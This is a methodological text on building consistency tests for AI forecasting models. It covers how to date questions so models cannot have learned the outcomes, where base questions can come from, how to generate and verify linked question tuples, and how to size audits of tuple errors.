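For every base question, the tester should record the day someone wrote it, the first day anyone could have known the answer, and the day the developer released the model. The answer can become known long before the resolution date. For example, "Will a woman become US president before 2040?" is answered on the day a woman takes office.

| Order of dates | Outcome leakage through training | Question leakage |
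|---|---|---|
| Model released, question written, answer known | Impossible | Impossible |
| Question written, model released, answer known | Impossible | Possible |
| Stated cutoff, answer known, model released | Possible | Possible |
| Answer known, stated cutoff, model released | Likely | Possible |

A test that relies on the stated cutoff alone can end up in the third row. Paleka, Goel and colleagues asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023, when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It answered that it had no record of a meeting. When they wrote in the system prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The example isn't conclusive, because newspapers were already discussing a visit in October and the model may have guessed the day.

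One suggestion is to leave a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff. But developers now release models sooner after the cutoff than they used to, so the buffer often reaches the release date anyway. Using the release date from the start is simpler.

A model can still receive information from after its release date if the developer updates its system prompt. Anthropic's Claude.AI app, running a model with a stated cutoff of November 2024, reportedly had a prompt that included the news that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025. Testers can avoid this by supplying their own system prompt. Search is a bigger problem because a forecaster with a search engine can read today's news. Its questions must still be open on the day the tester asks them, however old the model is.

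### Questions from prediction markets

Forecasting platforms already have questions written by people. Paleka and colleagues scraped more than 500 from Metaculus and Manifold, taking only questions that resolved between 1 May and 15 August 2024 and had originally been due to resolve in that period. The second condition matters because if a question about whether something will happen before 2036 has already resolved, the answer is almost certainly yes. GPT-4o then checked that each title matched its body, that the criteria were precise and that the question concerned real events, and only 242 questions passed.

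These questions were safe for the models of the time, judging by the stated cutoffs. GPT-4o's cutoff of October 2023 was at least six months before the first question resolved, which is longer than the suggested buffer. But OpenAI released the August version of GPT-4o when the question period was nearly over, so the dates alone couldn't rule out contamination, though it was unlikely. The set no longer qualifies for models trained in 2025 or 2026, because the questions had already resolved by then.

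Even if a market question resolves after the model's training cutoff, its wording, prices and traders' arguments may already be in the training data.

Paleka and colleagues needed resolved questions because they wanted to compare consistency with Brier scores. A tester who wants only a consistency score can use the many markets that are still open. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes Polymarket-Sim, which takes 30 questions a day from Polymarket events due to resolve the next day. Such questions suit researchers who want quick outcomes, but markets with a year or more to run are better for a consistency test because their questions stay usable longer.

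### Questions written from the news

Paleka and colleagues also wrote questions from news articles published in July and August 2024.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Articles collected | 1,019 |
| Articles suitable for yes/no questions | 744 |
| Draft questions | 832 |
| Final questions | 221 |
| Questions after varying places, companies and other details | 4,763 |
| Questions with a resolution attached | 2,667 |

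They first removed older articles that overlapped heavily with newer ones, because later news can contradict earlier reports. For example, one article reported that Joe Biden had confirmed his candidacy and a later one reported that he had withdrawn, so the two would have produced questions with opposite answers. GPT-4o then selected articles about concrete events and drafted questions from them. The researchers found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet phrased questions better but sometimes made up details, so they added a step that checks and rewrites each draft. GPT-4o also checked that the article settled the question, and only about 27% of the drafts were kept.

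Most questions taken directly from articles have the answer yes, because newspapers seldom report what didn't happen. A forecaster could therefore score well on such a set by favouring yes. To correct this, GPT-4o changed one or two details in each question while keeping its theme and date. A question about whether Tesla would complete a software upgrade for 1.5 million vehicles in China became a question about Ford in the United States. One about India's wheat and rapeseed harvest led to versions about Pakistan, Turkey and Iran.

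A language model with internet access then looked up the answers, with an error rate below 5%. It found answers for 2,667 questions, and 2,621 remained after the researchers dropped those where its answer contradicted the article. The set is less varied than its size suggests, because all the questions are derived from 221 originals, an average of about 12 per original. A forecaster with one mistaken idea about harvests could get many related questions wrong.

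The prompts also instruct the question writer to pretend that it is 1 October 2023 and to leave out anything that implies a later date. Without this rule, a question can reveal news from after the date on which the forecaster is supposed to be answering. The rule doesn't always work. One draft question is whether the listeria outbreak linked to Boar's Head deli meat will cause more than five deaths by August 2024. This reveals to a forecaster answering as of October 2023 that there will be an outbreak, which company it will involve and that people may die. Rewording the dates can't fix this, because any mention of the outbreak reveals that it will happen.

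A tester who asks about events that have not happened yet does not need to hide their outcomes from the model. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Between 27 September and 2 October 2025, language-model agents with web access used 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts for large companies to write 14,073 questions about events due between 15 October and 31 December. Other agents graded each question on its quality, its clarity and whether a machine could resolve it. Only questions with the top grade on all three were kept. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about 11% of the drafts.

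Web access greatly improved the questions. In earlier experiments without it, models wrote questions that were already pointless, such as whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025 when the organisers had postponed it to 2026.

About 29% of the 1,499 questions resolved as yes, so there was no surplus of yes answers to correct. An expert checked 100 of them and found three that nobody could resolve properly. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions are defective, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus. Their automatic resolver also got about 5% of answers wrong, but this doesn't affect a consistency score, because the score doesn't use the answers. Ambiguous questions do affect it, because a forecaster may interpret the same event differently in two questions of the same check.

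All these events had resolved by the end of 2025, so the questions are unsafe for any model released in 2026. The same is true of BTF-2, a set of 1,417 questions from the last three months of 2025, which FutureSearch released with web pages stored before the outcomes were known. The stored pages stop a forecaster from finding the outcomes by search, but they can't remove them from a newer model's training data.

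*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that someone has to plan and collect such a set while its questions are still open. The paper's benchmark, FABench, can generate questions for any start date, so a new model can be tested once some events after its cutoff have resolved. A consistency test can begin before any of the events resolve. Bosse and colleagues generated their questions in six days, and a tester could have started checking forecasts the same week.

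### Questions about the far future

Paleka and colleagues released a long-range set of questions generated without articles or markets. They gave GPT-4o six sample questions for style and a few tags, such as "Brazil" or "NBA", to vary the topics. GPT-4o wrote the titles, the researchers removed near-duplicates, and GPT-4o then added the resolution criteria and dates. After verification, they had 900 base questions, from which they built 300 tuples for each of the ten relation types.

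The prompt gave a target resolution date of 1 January 2028 and a creation date of 1 October 2024. The creation date was necessary because GPT-4o's training data ended about a year earlier. Without it, GPT-4o might have generated questions about events that had already happened, such as who would win the British election of July 2024.

When the set came out, no model could have learned any of the outcomes. That is no longer certain, as the two sample questions printed in the paper show. One asks whether Australia's GDP will grow by at least 3% a year for three consecutive years between October 2024 and January 2028. That period contains only three full calendar years, so one year below 3% makes the answer no. The figure for 2025 came out in early 2026. If it was below 3%, the answer has been public since then, almost two years before the resolution date. The answer may already have been no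 when GPT-4o wrote the question, because Australia's annual national accounts run from July to June and only two such years fit entirely inside the period.

The other sample question asks whether Switzerland will hold a national referendum on joining the European Union before January 2028. If a vote is held, the question resolves to yes immediately. Otherwise it stays open until the deadline, but the answer will be obvious by late 2027 if no vote is scheduled, because a national vote takes months to organise.

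Questions that ask whether something will happen "before" a date can thus become unsafe at any time, so a tester must look up each one before using it. Questions about the state of the world on a particular day stay safe longer. For example, nobody can know before 3 January 2028 whether a share price will close above $100 that day.

Unsettled questions can also become easier over time. A model trained on data up to mid-2026 has much more information about Australia's economy in this period than a model from 2024, and its probabilities will tend to be closer to 0 or 1. The newer model is using information that was public when it answered, so this isn't leakage. But if it gets a better consistency score on the 2028 set, part of the improvement may come from the questions having become easier.

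The whole set is public, so its wording may be in the training data of newer models. Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping some questions secret in a future version.

### Events built by rule from a data stream

A tester can also define events by a formula instead of writing questions by hand. Andrews and Sarkar did this for stock returns. They calculated the standard deviation of a stock's last 60 daily returns and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at one standard deviation down, zero and one standard deviation up. Four ranges form 2⁴ = 16 sets. The return can't fall in the empty set and must fall in the set of all four ranges, so the test uses the other 14 sets as its events.

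The number of possible outcomes multiplies with each added day, reaching 16 for two days and 256 for four. Every event comes from the same formula, so the tester knows all the logical relations between events and doesn't need a language model to verify them.

Andrews and Sarkar drew 100 stock-day pairs from between 15 August and 23 December 2025. OpenAI had released GPT-OSS-120B, the model they studied most closely, on 5 August, so it can't have learned any of the returns. These dates don't protect against leakage in newer models.

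They also asked the model about events that haven't happened yet. For each stock, they asked about the return on a single day, the first trading day after the second, fifth and tenth anniversary of the original date. The earliest of these days is in August 2027. They told the model to assume the company would still be listed, because otherwise the four ranges wouldn't cover every possibility. The guaranteed profit averaged 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077 per unit of stake at two, five and ten years, so the test still found inconsistencies in forecasts that nobody can grade yet.

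A data stream provides a new batch of events each trading day, so it never runs out. Its main limitation is its narrow subject, and Andrews and Sarkar say that their results are not direct evidence about other kinds of forecast. A developer can also use a public formula to generate unlimited practice questions of the same kind, so fresh dates protect against outcome leakage but not against targeted training.

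### Invented worlds

Events in an invented world have no reported outcome for the model to learn. In *Probability Contracts*, Chen and Li generated 1,000 small worlds, each a population divided into four groups. The prompt gives the size of each group and evidence about one randomly drawn member, such as the chance that a sensor would give the observed reading for a member of each group. The model must give the probability that this member has a certain property.

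In one of their worlds, the groups have 67, 85, 9 and 79 members, and the chances of the reading in each group are 1/2, 9/10, 1 and 1/2. Multiplying each group's size by its chance gives weights of 33.5, 76.5, 9 and 39.5, which total 158.5. Event A is that the member belongs to one of the first two groups, so its probability is (33.5 + 76.5)/158.5, or about 0.694.

For each world, the tester also asks the model for the probabilities of the negation of A, a second event B, "A and B", and "A given B". The tester can then check negation, conjunction and conditional probability, and see how far each answer is from the truth.

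Chen and Li compared digital fingerprints to make sure that none of their worlds matched the 2,700 in earlier versions of their benchmark. They note that this doesn't prove the worlds were absent from the models' training data. That limitation hardly matters to a tester, because a program can generate a thousand new worlds whenever they are needed.

However, these questions test little besides calculation. The prompt contains everything the model needs, so a model that is good at arithmetic could pass every check and still give inconsistent election forecasts. The worlds are most useful as a control. If a model fails on them, its inconsistent forecasts of real events may come from handling probabilities badly rather than from confused beliefs about the real world.

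*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated worlds whose outcomes are harder to calculate. The researchers run a simulator partway and write a report on the state of its world, and the language model forecasts what will happen next. The simulators are Micropolis, an open-source version of SimCity; FreeCiv, a strategy game in which five civilizations compete; and Starsim, a model of how diseases spread. To estimate the true probabilities, the researchers restart the simulation from the same point 1,000 times with different random numbers and count how often each event occurs.

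Probabilities estimated from these counts have a small random error. For an event with a probability of 0.5, the standard error after 1,000 runs is √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or about 0.016. Conditional probabilities are less precise because they use only the runs in which the condition occurred. If the condition occurred in 100 runs, the standard error rises to 0.05. But estimates that all come from the same runs satisfy the rules of probability exactly. For instance, the share of runs in which P occurs, multiplied by the share of those runs in which Q also occurs, always equals the share in which both occur.

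A tester can generate new simulated worlds quickly, since a thousand ten-year runs of a Micropolis city take under two minutes on one processor core. Because the worlds are new and private, the tester doesn't need to know the model's training cutoff. Once someone publishes a world with its settings, however, a developer can rerun it and train on the results, so each test needs new worlds. Lee and colleagues also point out that the simulators are probably in the training data. A model may therefore know the rules of SimCity well without having seen a particular city.

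Models that forecast well in simulated worlds also seem to forecast well in the real one, at least in accuracy. Model rankings on ForecastBench-Sim correlated at 0.90 with rankings on FutureEval and 0.86 with those on Prophet Arena, another forecasting benchmark, but only 0.37 with those on ForecastBench. After Lee and colleagues adjusted for the models' general ability, none of the three correlations was clearly different from zero. Simulated worlds are therefore a useful addition to real events, but there isn't enough evidence to use them as a replacement.

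### Benchmarks that keep publishing new questions

A tester who wants real events without running a pipeline can take them from a benchmark that publishes new questions regularly. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest well-documented supply. Every night, its system collects questions from nine sources and removes those that have resolved or are of low quality. The question bank held 6,435 questions when the paper was written.

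| Source | What it provides | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Prediction market | 915 |
| Metaculus | Forecasting platform | 722 |
| Manifold | Prediction market | 405 |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Forecasting platform | 18 |
| ACLED | Data on armed conflict and protests | 3,220 |
| Yahoo! Finance | Share prices | 509 |
| Wikipedia | Facts that change over time | 428 |
| FRED | US economic data | 166 |
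| DBnomics | Economic and other statistics | 52 |

The last five sources work like the stock returns of Andrews and Sarkar. A template turns each data series into a question, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will exceed this month's figure by at least 10%. Each question has eight resolution dates, from 7 days to 10 years ahead, so the 4,375 data questions require 35,000 forecasts. The ten-year questions from a round published in 2026 will stay open until 2036.

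At first, each round had 1,000 questions, half of which paired other questions from the same round. By April 2026, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a round had 500, divided equally between markets and data. A new round comes out every two weeks, for a total of about 13,000 questions a year. Some questions repeat, and in the rounds used for that paper, 400 question-date pairs came from only 355 distinct questions. A tester who needs questions written after a model's release should check when each one first appeared on its original platform, because a question in this month's round may have been on Metaculus for years.

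Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says ForecastBench has no risk of contamination because nobody knows the outcomes when the models answer. This is true of the current round, but if a tester gives last year's round to this year's model, many of the answers will have been in the news before the model's release.

ForecastBench needs outcomes for its rankings, and it now waits 50 days before adding a new model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* Testing consistency on the same questions doesn't require outcomes, so a tester can score the model on its first day.

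ForecastBench is weaker in its choice of topics. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes it for including questions about chess players' ratings, which matter little to most users of forecasts. A tester can leave these questions out, since a consistency test doesn't have to cover every question in the round.

### What to do when a new model comes out

Every fixed set of questions about real events eventually becomes unsafe because newer models may have learned the outcomes, so testers have to recheck the dates at each model release. The table shows this check for a model without search released in December 2026.

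| Questions | When the answers became or will become known | Usable? |
|---|---|---|
| Market set from Paleka and colleagues | May to August 2024 | No |
| News set from Paleka and colleagues | July and August 2024 | No |
| Next-day returns from Andrews and Sarkar | August to December 2025 | No |
| News set from Bosse and colleagues | October to December 2025 | No |
| 2028 set from Paleka and colleagues | Any time from October 2024 | Only after checking each question |
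| Two-year returns from Andrews and Sarkar | From August 2027 | Yes |
| ForecastBench questions still open at the model's release | From days to ten years after publication | Yes |
| New private simulated worlds | When the tester runs the simulation | Yes |

Yuan and colleagues followed the strict rule in their test of forecast reconciliation. The model they trained came out in April 2026, and they tested it only on ForecastBench questions published between 10 May and 5 July. They also required every training question to resolve before the first validation question appeared, and every validation question to resolve before the first test question appeared. Otherwise the model could have learned an event's outcome in training and used it in the test.

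It is safer to remove a tuple as soon as any of its base questions has an answer. When Paleka and colleagues combine two base questions, the new question takes the later of the two resolution dates. If P was due in 2025 and Q is due in 2028, then "P and Q" has the date 2028, although the outcome of P is already known. A tester who checks only the later date will keep this partly settled tuple.

This rule removes a larger share of tuples than of base questions. Suppose a fifth of the base questions have been settled and the questions in a tuple settle independently of each other. Then 0.8² = 64% of tuples built from two base questions survive, and 0.8³ ≈ 51% of those built from three. More tuples survive when related questions settle together, as they often do.

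Testers can replace some of the lost questions by giving them new dates. This is easy for template questions, such as those about share prices or protests in Niger, because the program can fill in the latest figures. It also works for many of the varied news questions; for example, Ford could still complete a large software upgrade by the end of 2027. It doesn't work for an event that is over, such as the listeria outbreak. Testers also need to recheck the wording and numbers of each redated question, because the real figure may have long since passed a threshold that was uncertain in 2024.

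## Building linked questions automatically and by hand

Once a tester has safe base questions, a language model can turn them into thousands of tuples in a day. But the test may count mistakes in the tuples as violations by the forecaster.

### Choosing which events to combine

Negation, Paraphrase and Consequence each start from a single base question. The other relation types combine two, or three in the case of CondCond. The 900 base questions in the 2028 set alone form 404,550 pairs, but most of the possible combinations produce questions nobody would want answered. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030, given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40% by 2040.

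For each relation type, the researchers take 2,000 possible combinations and have a language model rate each from 0 to 10. The model first thinks of reasons why someone might care about the two events together, then scores how realistic those reasons are. The instructions include a good pair and a bad one. The good example pairs Donald Trump winning the 2024 election with US growth above 3.5% in 2025, because the result might affect the economy. The bad example pairs his win with a new men's deadlift record. The researchers keep the 200 highest-scoring combinations.

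Relevance also makes the checks harder to pass. If events P and Q are unrelated, a forecaster can repeat its answer to Q for "Q given P", multiply the probabilities of P and Q for "P and Q", and pass the Cond check without considering how one event affects the other.

Pairing questions by topic isn't enough to link them. Bosse and colleagues, who wanted varied questions, had GPT-5.2 compare 180 pairs of their generated questions, each pair drawn from a single topic such as court cases or space launches. In 126 of the pairs (70%), the two questions had no entity or event in common.

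Very closely related events cause a different problem, because one may imply the other or rule it out. If P is a Democratic majority in the House of Representatives and Q is a Republican one, both can't happen, and the probability of Q given P is trivially zero. Paleka and colleagues also tried generating new questions around a single source question, including its prerequisites and consequences. This makes it easy to produce relevant questions, but if Q really is a prerequisite of P, then P can't happen without Q. For each pair, a tester should consider four outcomes (both events, only P, only Q, neither) and drop the pair if any of them is impossible.

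### Writing the tuple

One question pair in Paleka and colleagues' paper is about AI policy in the United States and Canada. The table shows how the pair becomes a tuple. The paper gives only the questions' titles, so the criteria in the table are invented.

| Question | Wording | What counts as yes |
|---|---|---|
| P | Will the US enact a law on the ethical use of AI in energy management before 1 January 2028? | The bill has become federal law by then |
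| Q | Will Canada put a nationwide AI policy into effect before 1 January 2028? | A new policy binds every federal department by then |
| ¬P | Will the US reach 1 January 2028 without having enacted such a law? | Anything else: no bill, a defeated bill, a veto that stands, or a law that comes too late |
| P and Q | Will both of these happen before 1 January 2028: (a) the US law, (b) the Canadian policy? | Both sets of criteria, in full |
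| Q given P | If the US enacts the law before 1 January 2028, will Canada put the policy into effect before the same date? | As for Q; void if the US does not enact the law |

The word "new" in Q matters because Canada has had a national AI strategy since 2017. Without that word, a forecaster could reasonably think the answer is already yes.

The forecaster answers each question separately, so a combined question has to contain every detail of both base questions. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o merge the two sets of criteria into a single natural text, which they say only the newest models in 2024 could do properly. They rejected the simpler method of copying both original questions into the body and stating the logical operation. They did so because an unnatural format might change how a forecaster answers, and because they hoped that a later version would have a strong model judge whether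 forecasts make sense together, without relying on simple logical operations.

A program can copy questions without losing a word, so copying is probably the safer choice for a test that uses only the ten relation types. A tester who worries about the format can build a few hundred tuples both ways and compare the violation rates. If the merged versions produce more violations, the tester can read the tuples that differ to see whether merging introduced mistakes.

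The combined question takes the later of the two base questions' resolution dates, so its text has to keep each event's own deadline. If Canada had until 2030, the combined question would have a resolution date in 2030, but the US law would still have to pass before 2028. The forecaster is given the resolution date along with the title and body, so if the merged text drops the 2028 deadline, the forecaster will reasonably treat 2030 as the deadline for both countries.

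In the conditional question, "given that the US enacts the law" can suggest that the US acts first and Canada responds. The Cond rule doesn't require this order, so the question body should say that Canada's policy counts even if it comes a year before the US law.

None of this costs much. In a related experiment, Paleka and colleagues counted 49 model calls to build one tuple of each type around a question and collect the forecasts. By their formula, 28 of those calls build the tuples. With GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024, all 49 calls cost about two cents in total. These figures exclude relevance ratings and verification.

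### How tuples go wrong

A negation is faulty if the answer to both it and the original question can be no. Suppose the model writes the negation of P as "Will both houses of Congress fail to pass such a law?" If both houses pass the bill but the president vetoes it, the answer to both questions is no. A forecaster that gives P 0.10 and the supposed negation 0.70 may be consistent, with the remaining 0.20 covering a veto or a late signature. Yet its arbitrage score would be 0.067, nearly seven times the threshold for a failure. Fluri and colleagues avoided this problem in one question by using a numerical cutoff, since either more than half of the US Senate will be women in 2035 or half or fewer will be.

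A consequence is invalid when it depends on an unstated assumption. In the instructions for the verifying model, Paleka and colleagues include the claim that if at least half of the world's population lives in Asia by 2050, then Asia will have at least 3 billion residents. This follows only if the world still has at least 6 billion people. Asia already has well over 4 billion, so the pair would rarely cause a false violation, but the verifier is right to reject it. Such assumptions are easy to miss. In another example, they tell the model to accept that a computer that can receive emails must be connected to the internet, but an office network can deliver mail internally without an internet connection.

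The same instructions rule out a consequence that is just vaguer than the original. If P defines an epidemic as more than 15 infections per 100,000 people over two weeks, Q can't define it as "a large number" of infections. It can lower the threshold to 10, because any outbreak that passes 15 has also passed 10.

"Or" is ambiguous in ordinary English. "Will the US pass the law or will Canada adopt the policy?" sounds like a request to choose between them. Even if a forecaster treats it as a yes/no question, it may interpret "or" as excluding the case where both happen. Suppose it gives P 0.20, Q 0.30 and "both" 0.10. The probability of at least one is then 0.40, but the probability of exactly one is 0.30. If it answers 0.30, it passes the Or check but fails AndOr by 0.10, solely because of the wording. Paleka and colleagues tell the model to write "Will either of the following occur: (a)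 … (b) …?" Adding "or both" would be safer still.

Merging questions can also drop criteria. Suppose a forecaster assigns 0.30 to P and only 0.10 to Q, because Q requires a policy that binds every federal department. If the merged question drops that requirement and accepts any new Canadian policy, 0.20 may be a sensible answer for "both". The And check then records a violation, with an arbitrage score of about 0.02, because 0.20 is higher than the probability of Q alone.

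Some faults are already in the base questions, and one faulty question can spoil all the tuples built from it. The title of one question in Paleka and colleagues' paper asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030, but its body allows until 31 December 2030. A model that writes the negation from the title and the conjunction from the body will produce questions with different deadlines. Another question, about India's wheat and rapeseed harvest, defines success in two ways: reaching the five-year average, and exceeding it by 5%. The version about Pakistan has the same two definitions.

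People make these mistakes too. Bosse and colleagues advise their question-writing model to replace vague events with measurable ones, for example by asking about missiles instead of war between China and Taiwan. In their example, the war question has a deadline of 2027 and the missile question has one of 2025. The advice is good for single questions, but in a tuple the measurable event has to replace the vague one in every question, because more than ten missiles in a day is not the same event as a war.

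### Verification by a second model call

Paleka and colleagues pass each finished tuple to another model call, which rejects it if the relation doesn't hold. They improved the pipeline's instructions partly by reviewing questions themselves. On one review form, for a question about facial recognition in Britain, the reviewer objected that the list of acceptable news organisations was open-ended and replaced it with six names. The rewritten question has another fault. A system in "any part" of the country's public spaces counts under one sentence, but under a later one, a system limited to certain cities counts if there are plans to extend it nationwide. A system in London with no such plans satisfies the first sentence but apparently not the second.

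The best recent evidence on verification comes from the audit that Yuan and colleagues published in November 2026. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write questions linked to the ForecastBench questions in their test set. It wrote negations, ladders and partitions. A ladder is a chain of events where each implies the next (a candidate who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%). A partition is a set of three or more outcomes of which exactly one must happen. A language-model judge then approved or rejected each group of questions.

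| Relation | Candidate groups | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 1,581 | 1,580 | 0.1% |
| Ladder | 1,587 | 1,562 | 1.6% |
| Partition | 404 | 369 | 8.7% |

The rejection rates match the difficulty of the task. A negation has to cover everything the original leaves out, and a model can often do this by adding "not". In a partition, several separately written outcomes have to cover every possibility without overlapping. "Inflation between 2% and 3%" and "inflation between 3% and 4%" overlap at exactly 3%, and neither covers a fall in prices.

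The researchers then took 50 approved groups of each kind at random and read them. They found no group in which the relation failed.

It helps if the verifier is a different model from the writer. Bosse and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from resolving questions with three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro, two with the same instructions and one with different instructions. The two identical copies disagreed with each other on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third on 100 to 102. None of the three would have declared any of the 1,499 questions unresolvable. All five such verdicts came from Claude Opus 4.5, which ran only on the disputed questions, so asking the same Gemini model again would have missed them.

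### What an audit can prove

Finding no faults in 50 groups doesn't mean there are none. Suppose a share p of the approved tuples is faulty. A randomly chosen tuple is sound with probability 1 − p, so 50 are all sound with probability (1 − p)⁵⁰. If 10% of the tuples were faulty, this would happen only about once in 200 audits. To get the usual 95% bound, we look for the p at which a clean audit has a 5% chance:

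(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.0582.

This is the 5.82% that Yuan and colleagues report for each relation type. Pooling all 150 reviews gives an upper limit of 1.98% on the average of the three error rates, with each type weighted equally. The rate for any one type could still be higher. The equal weighting also doesn't match the approved groups, since only 369 of the 3,511 were partitions.

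To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the tuples are faulty, a tester needs n reviews with no faults, where 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05. This means n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, so the tester needs 299 reviews. If the tester allows one fault in the sample, the number rises to 473. The tester has to choose between these plans before starting, because extending an audit whenever a fault turns up makes the bound too optimistic.

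| Bound on the share of faulty tuples | Reviews needed if none is faulty | Reviews needed if one is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 |

These figures assume a very large supply of tuples. A small fixed set needs fewer reviews because each review covers a noticeable share of the set. The 2028 set has 300 tuples of each relation type. For each type, reviewing 158 tuples and finding no faults gives 95% confidence that at most three of the 300 are faulty.

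An audit of 50 partitions can miss faulty ones. The judge rejected 35 of the 404. If all 35 were faulty and the judge catches four out of five faulty partitions, about nine more got through, or 2.4% of the 369 it approved. A random sample of 50 approved partitions would include none of those nine about 30% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer spots every fault. If reviewers notice only 80% of them, a clean audit of 50 supports a bound of 5.82%/0.8, or about 7.3%. The question about facial recognition suggests that this is a realistic worry. Reviewers will probably catch more faults if they try to invent a story in which each forbidden combination of answers happens, instead of just judging whether the questions look right. A negation pair forbids yes-yes and no-no, and a reviewer looking for a no-no in the earlier example would soon think of a presidential veto.

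### What faulty tuples do to the score

Let f be the share of faulty tuples, r the share of those that register as violations, and v the forecaster's true violation rate on sound tuples. The test then reports

observed rate = (1 − f) × v + f × r.

If 3% of the tuples are faulty and 60% of those register as violations, a model with a true violation rate of 2% appears to have a rate of 0.97 × 2% + 0.03 × 60% = 3.7%. Almost half of its recorded violations are the tester's mistakes. A 3% error rate therefore nearly doubles the apparent violation rate of a good forecaster, though it has little effect on that of a poor one.

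| Share of faulty tuples | Observed rate if the true rate is 2% | Observed rate if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 30.0% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 30.3% |
| 3% | 3.7% | 30.9% |
| 5.82% | 5.4% | 31.7% |

The last row uses the bound from Yuan and colleagues' audit. Their result is enough to show that a forecaster with a 30% violation rate is inconsistent, but not to measure a rate of 2%, because a clean audit of 50 still allows an observed rate of 5.4%.

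Faulty tuples can distort comparisons between forecasters because they don't affect all forecasters equally. A model that reads the criteria carefully is more likely to notice that a "negation" leaves a gap, and so to give two probabilities that don't add up to 1, while a careless model may read only the titles and give two that do. Suppose 3% of tuples are faulty, and these register as violations 90% of the time for the careful model and 30% for the careless one. If their true violation rates are 1% and 2%, the test will show 3.7% for the careful model and 2.8% for the careless one, wrongly ranking the careless model as more consistent.

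The remedy that takes the least work is to review the tuples on which forecasters fail. In a set of 3,000 tuples with the original figures (3% faulty, 60% of those registering as violations, a true violation rate of 2%), the test records about 112 violations, 54 of them from faulty tuples. A reviewer who reads those 112 tuples can find 54 of the 90 faulty ones, while a random sample of the same size would contain only three or four. Removing the 54 brings the observed rate back to about 2.0%.

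This review is fair only if the tester removes a faulty tuple from every forecaster's score. The reviewer also shouldn't see the forecasts or know which model failed, because they might make excuses for a favourite. Mixing in some tuples that every forecaster passed helps prevent this bias. The review can't replace the random audit, because the tuples that cause failures are a biased sample.

Selecting tuples because models fail them is risky for the same reason. If a tester builds a "hard" set from the 112 failures without reading them, nearly half of its tuples will be faulty.

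### Generated, hand-written and rule-based tuples compared

A tester can also write tuples by hand, or have a program build them from templates without any language model.

| | Generated by a model | Written by hand | Built by rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About a cent for ten tuples on a cheap model, plus review | Perhaps half an hour per tuple | Almost nothing once the rule exists |
| Faulty relations | None found in 150 reviews | Some, at an unknown rate | None if the rule is right, possibly thousands if it is wrong |
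| Variety | Wide, if news articles supply the subjects | Wide, but in small numbers | Narrow |
| Naturalness | Usually good | Best | Often stilted, with many unrelated pairs |
| Predictability to a trainer | Moderate | Low while the tuples are secret | High |
| Bias from the generating model | Likely | None, unless a model helps | None |

Writing tuples by hand takes too long for large sets. If each took half an hour, which is only a guess, 3,000 tuples would take 1,500 hours. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues built a set mostly automatically, with human checking. It had 380 questions in 1,220 variants, including 50 questions about quantities that can only rise or fall and 51 tuples for Bayes' rule. They wrote some of these themselves, had GPT-4 produce similar ones and filtered the results by hand. For Bayes' rule, they picked events that were neither independent nor linked by an obvious cause.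 A relevance score from 0 to 10 only approximates that judgement.

Fluri and colleagues reviewed the set by hand, but they admit that they may have missed some unsound checks, such as paraphrases that could describe different events. One of their printed examples has this weakness. It asks whether Cavendish bananas will fall below half of global exports "by 2035" in one version and "before 2035" in the other, and some readers will take "by 2035" to include that year.

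Human-written questions are not a reliable standard either. Questions on Metaculus have turned out defective about twice as often as Bosse and colleagues estimate for their generated ones. This comparison is less favourable to machines than it looks, because the estimate for generated questions comes from only three cases (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) and those questions ran for less than three months. Metaculus questions can stay open for years, which gives them more time to go wrong. When expert forecasters read 149 of the generated questions, they rejected 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Overall, a good pipeline in 2025 seems to have written single questions about as well as people do.

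A tuple is more likely than a single question to contain a defect. If 4% of base questions are defective, about 7.8% of pairs and 11.5% of triples contain at least one defective question. Not all of these produce false violations. Ambiguous wording can stop the probabilities of an event and its negation from adding up to 1, but missing data doesn't. Bosse and colleagues' three unresolvable questions all lacked data. Two relied on sources that didn't publish it, and the third failed because a government shutdown halted the collection of statistics.

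Rule-based construction is strongest on quantity. Karger and colleagues calculate that the questions in ForecastBench's bank form 6,178,674 pairs, counting only pairs from the same source. In the original version of the benchmark, they asked forecasters for the probability of each of the four outcomes of each pair. These probabilities must add up to 1, and the probability of "both" plus that of "only the first" must equal the forecaster's answer to the first question on its own. The same rule applies to the second question. Each pair provides these three checks without anyone writing a new criterion.

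However, random pairing produces many combinations nobody would ask about. Karger and colleagues give the example of a record high for the S&P 500 share index paired with a Spanish victory in the next men's World Cup. Bosse and colleagues object that questions built from regular data series tend to be closely correlated or trivial, which makes a large set less informative than its size suggests.

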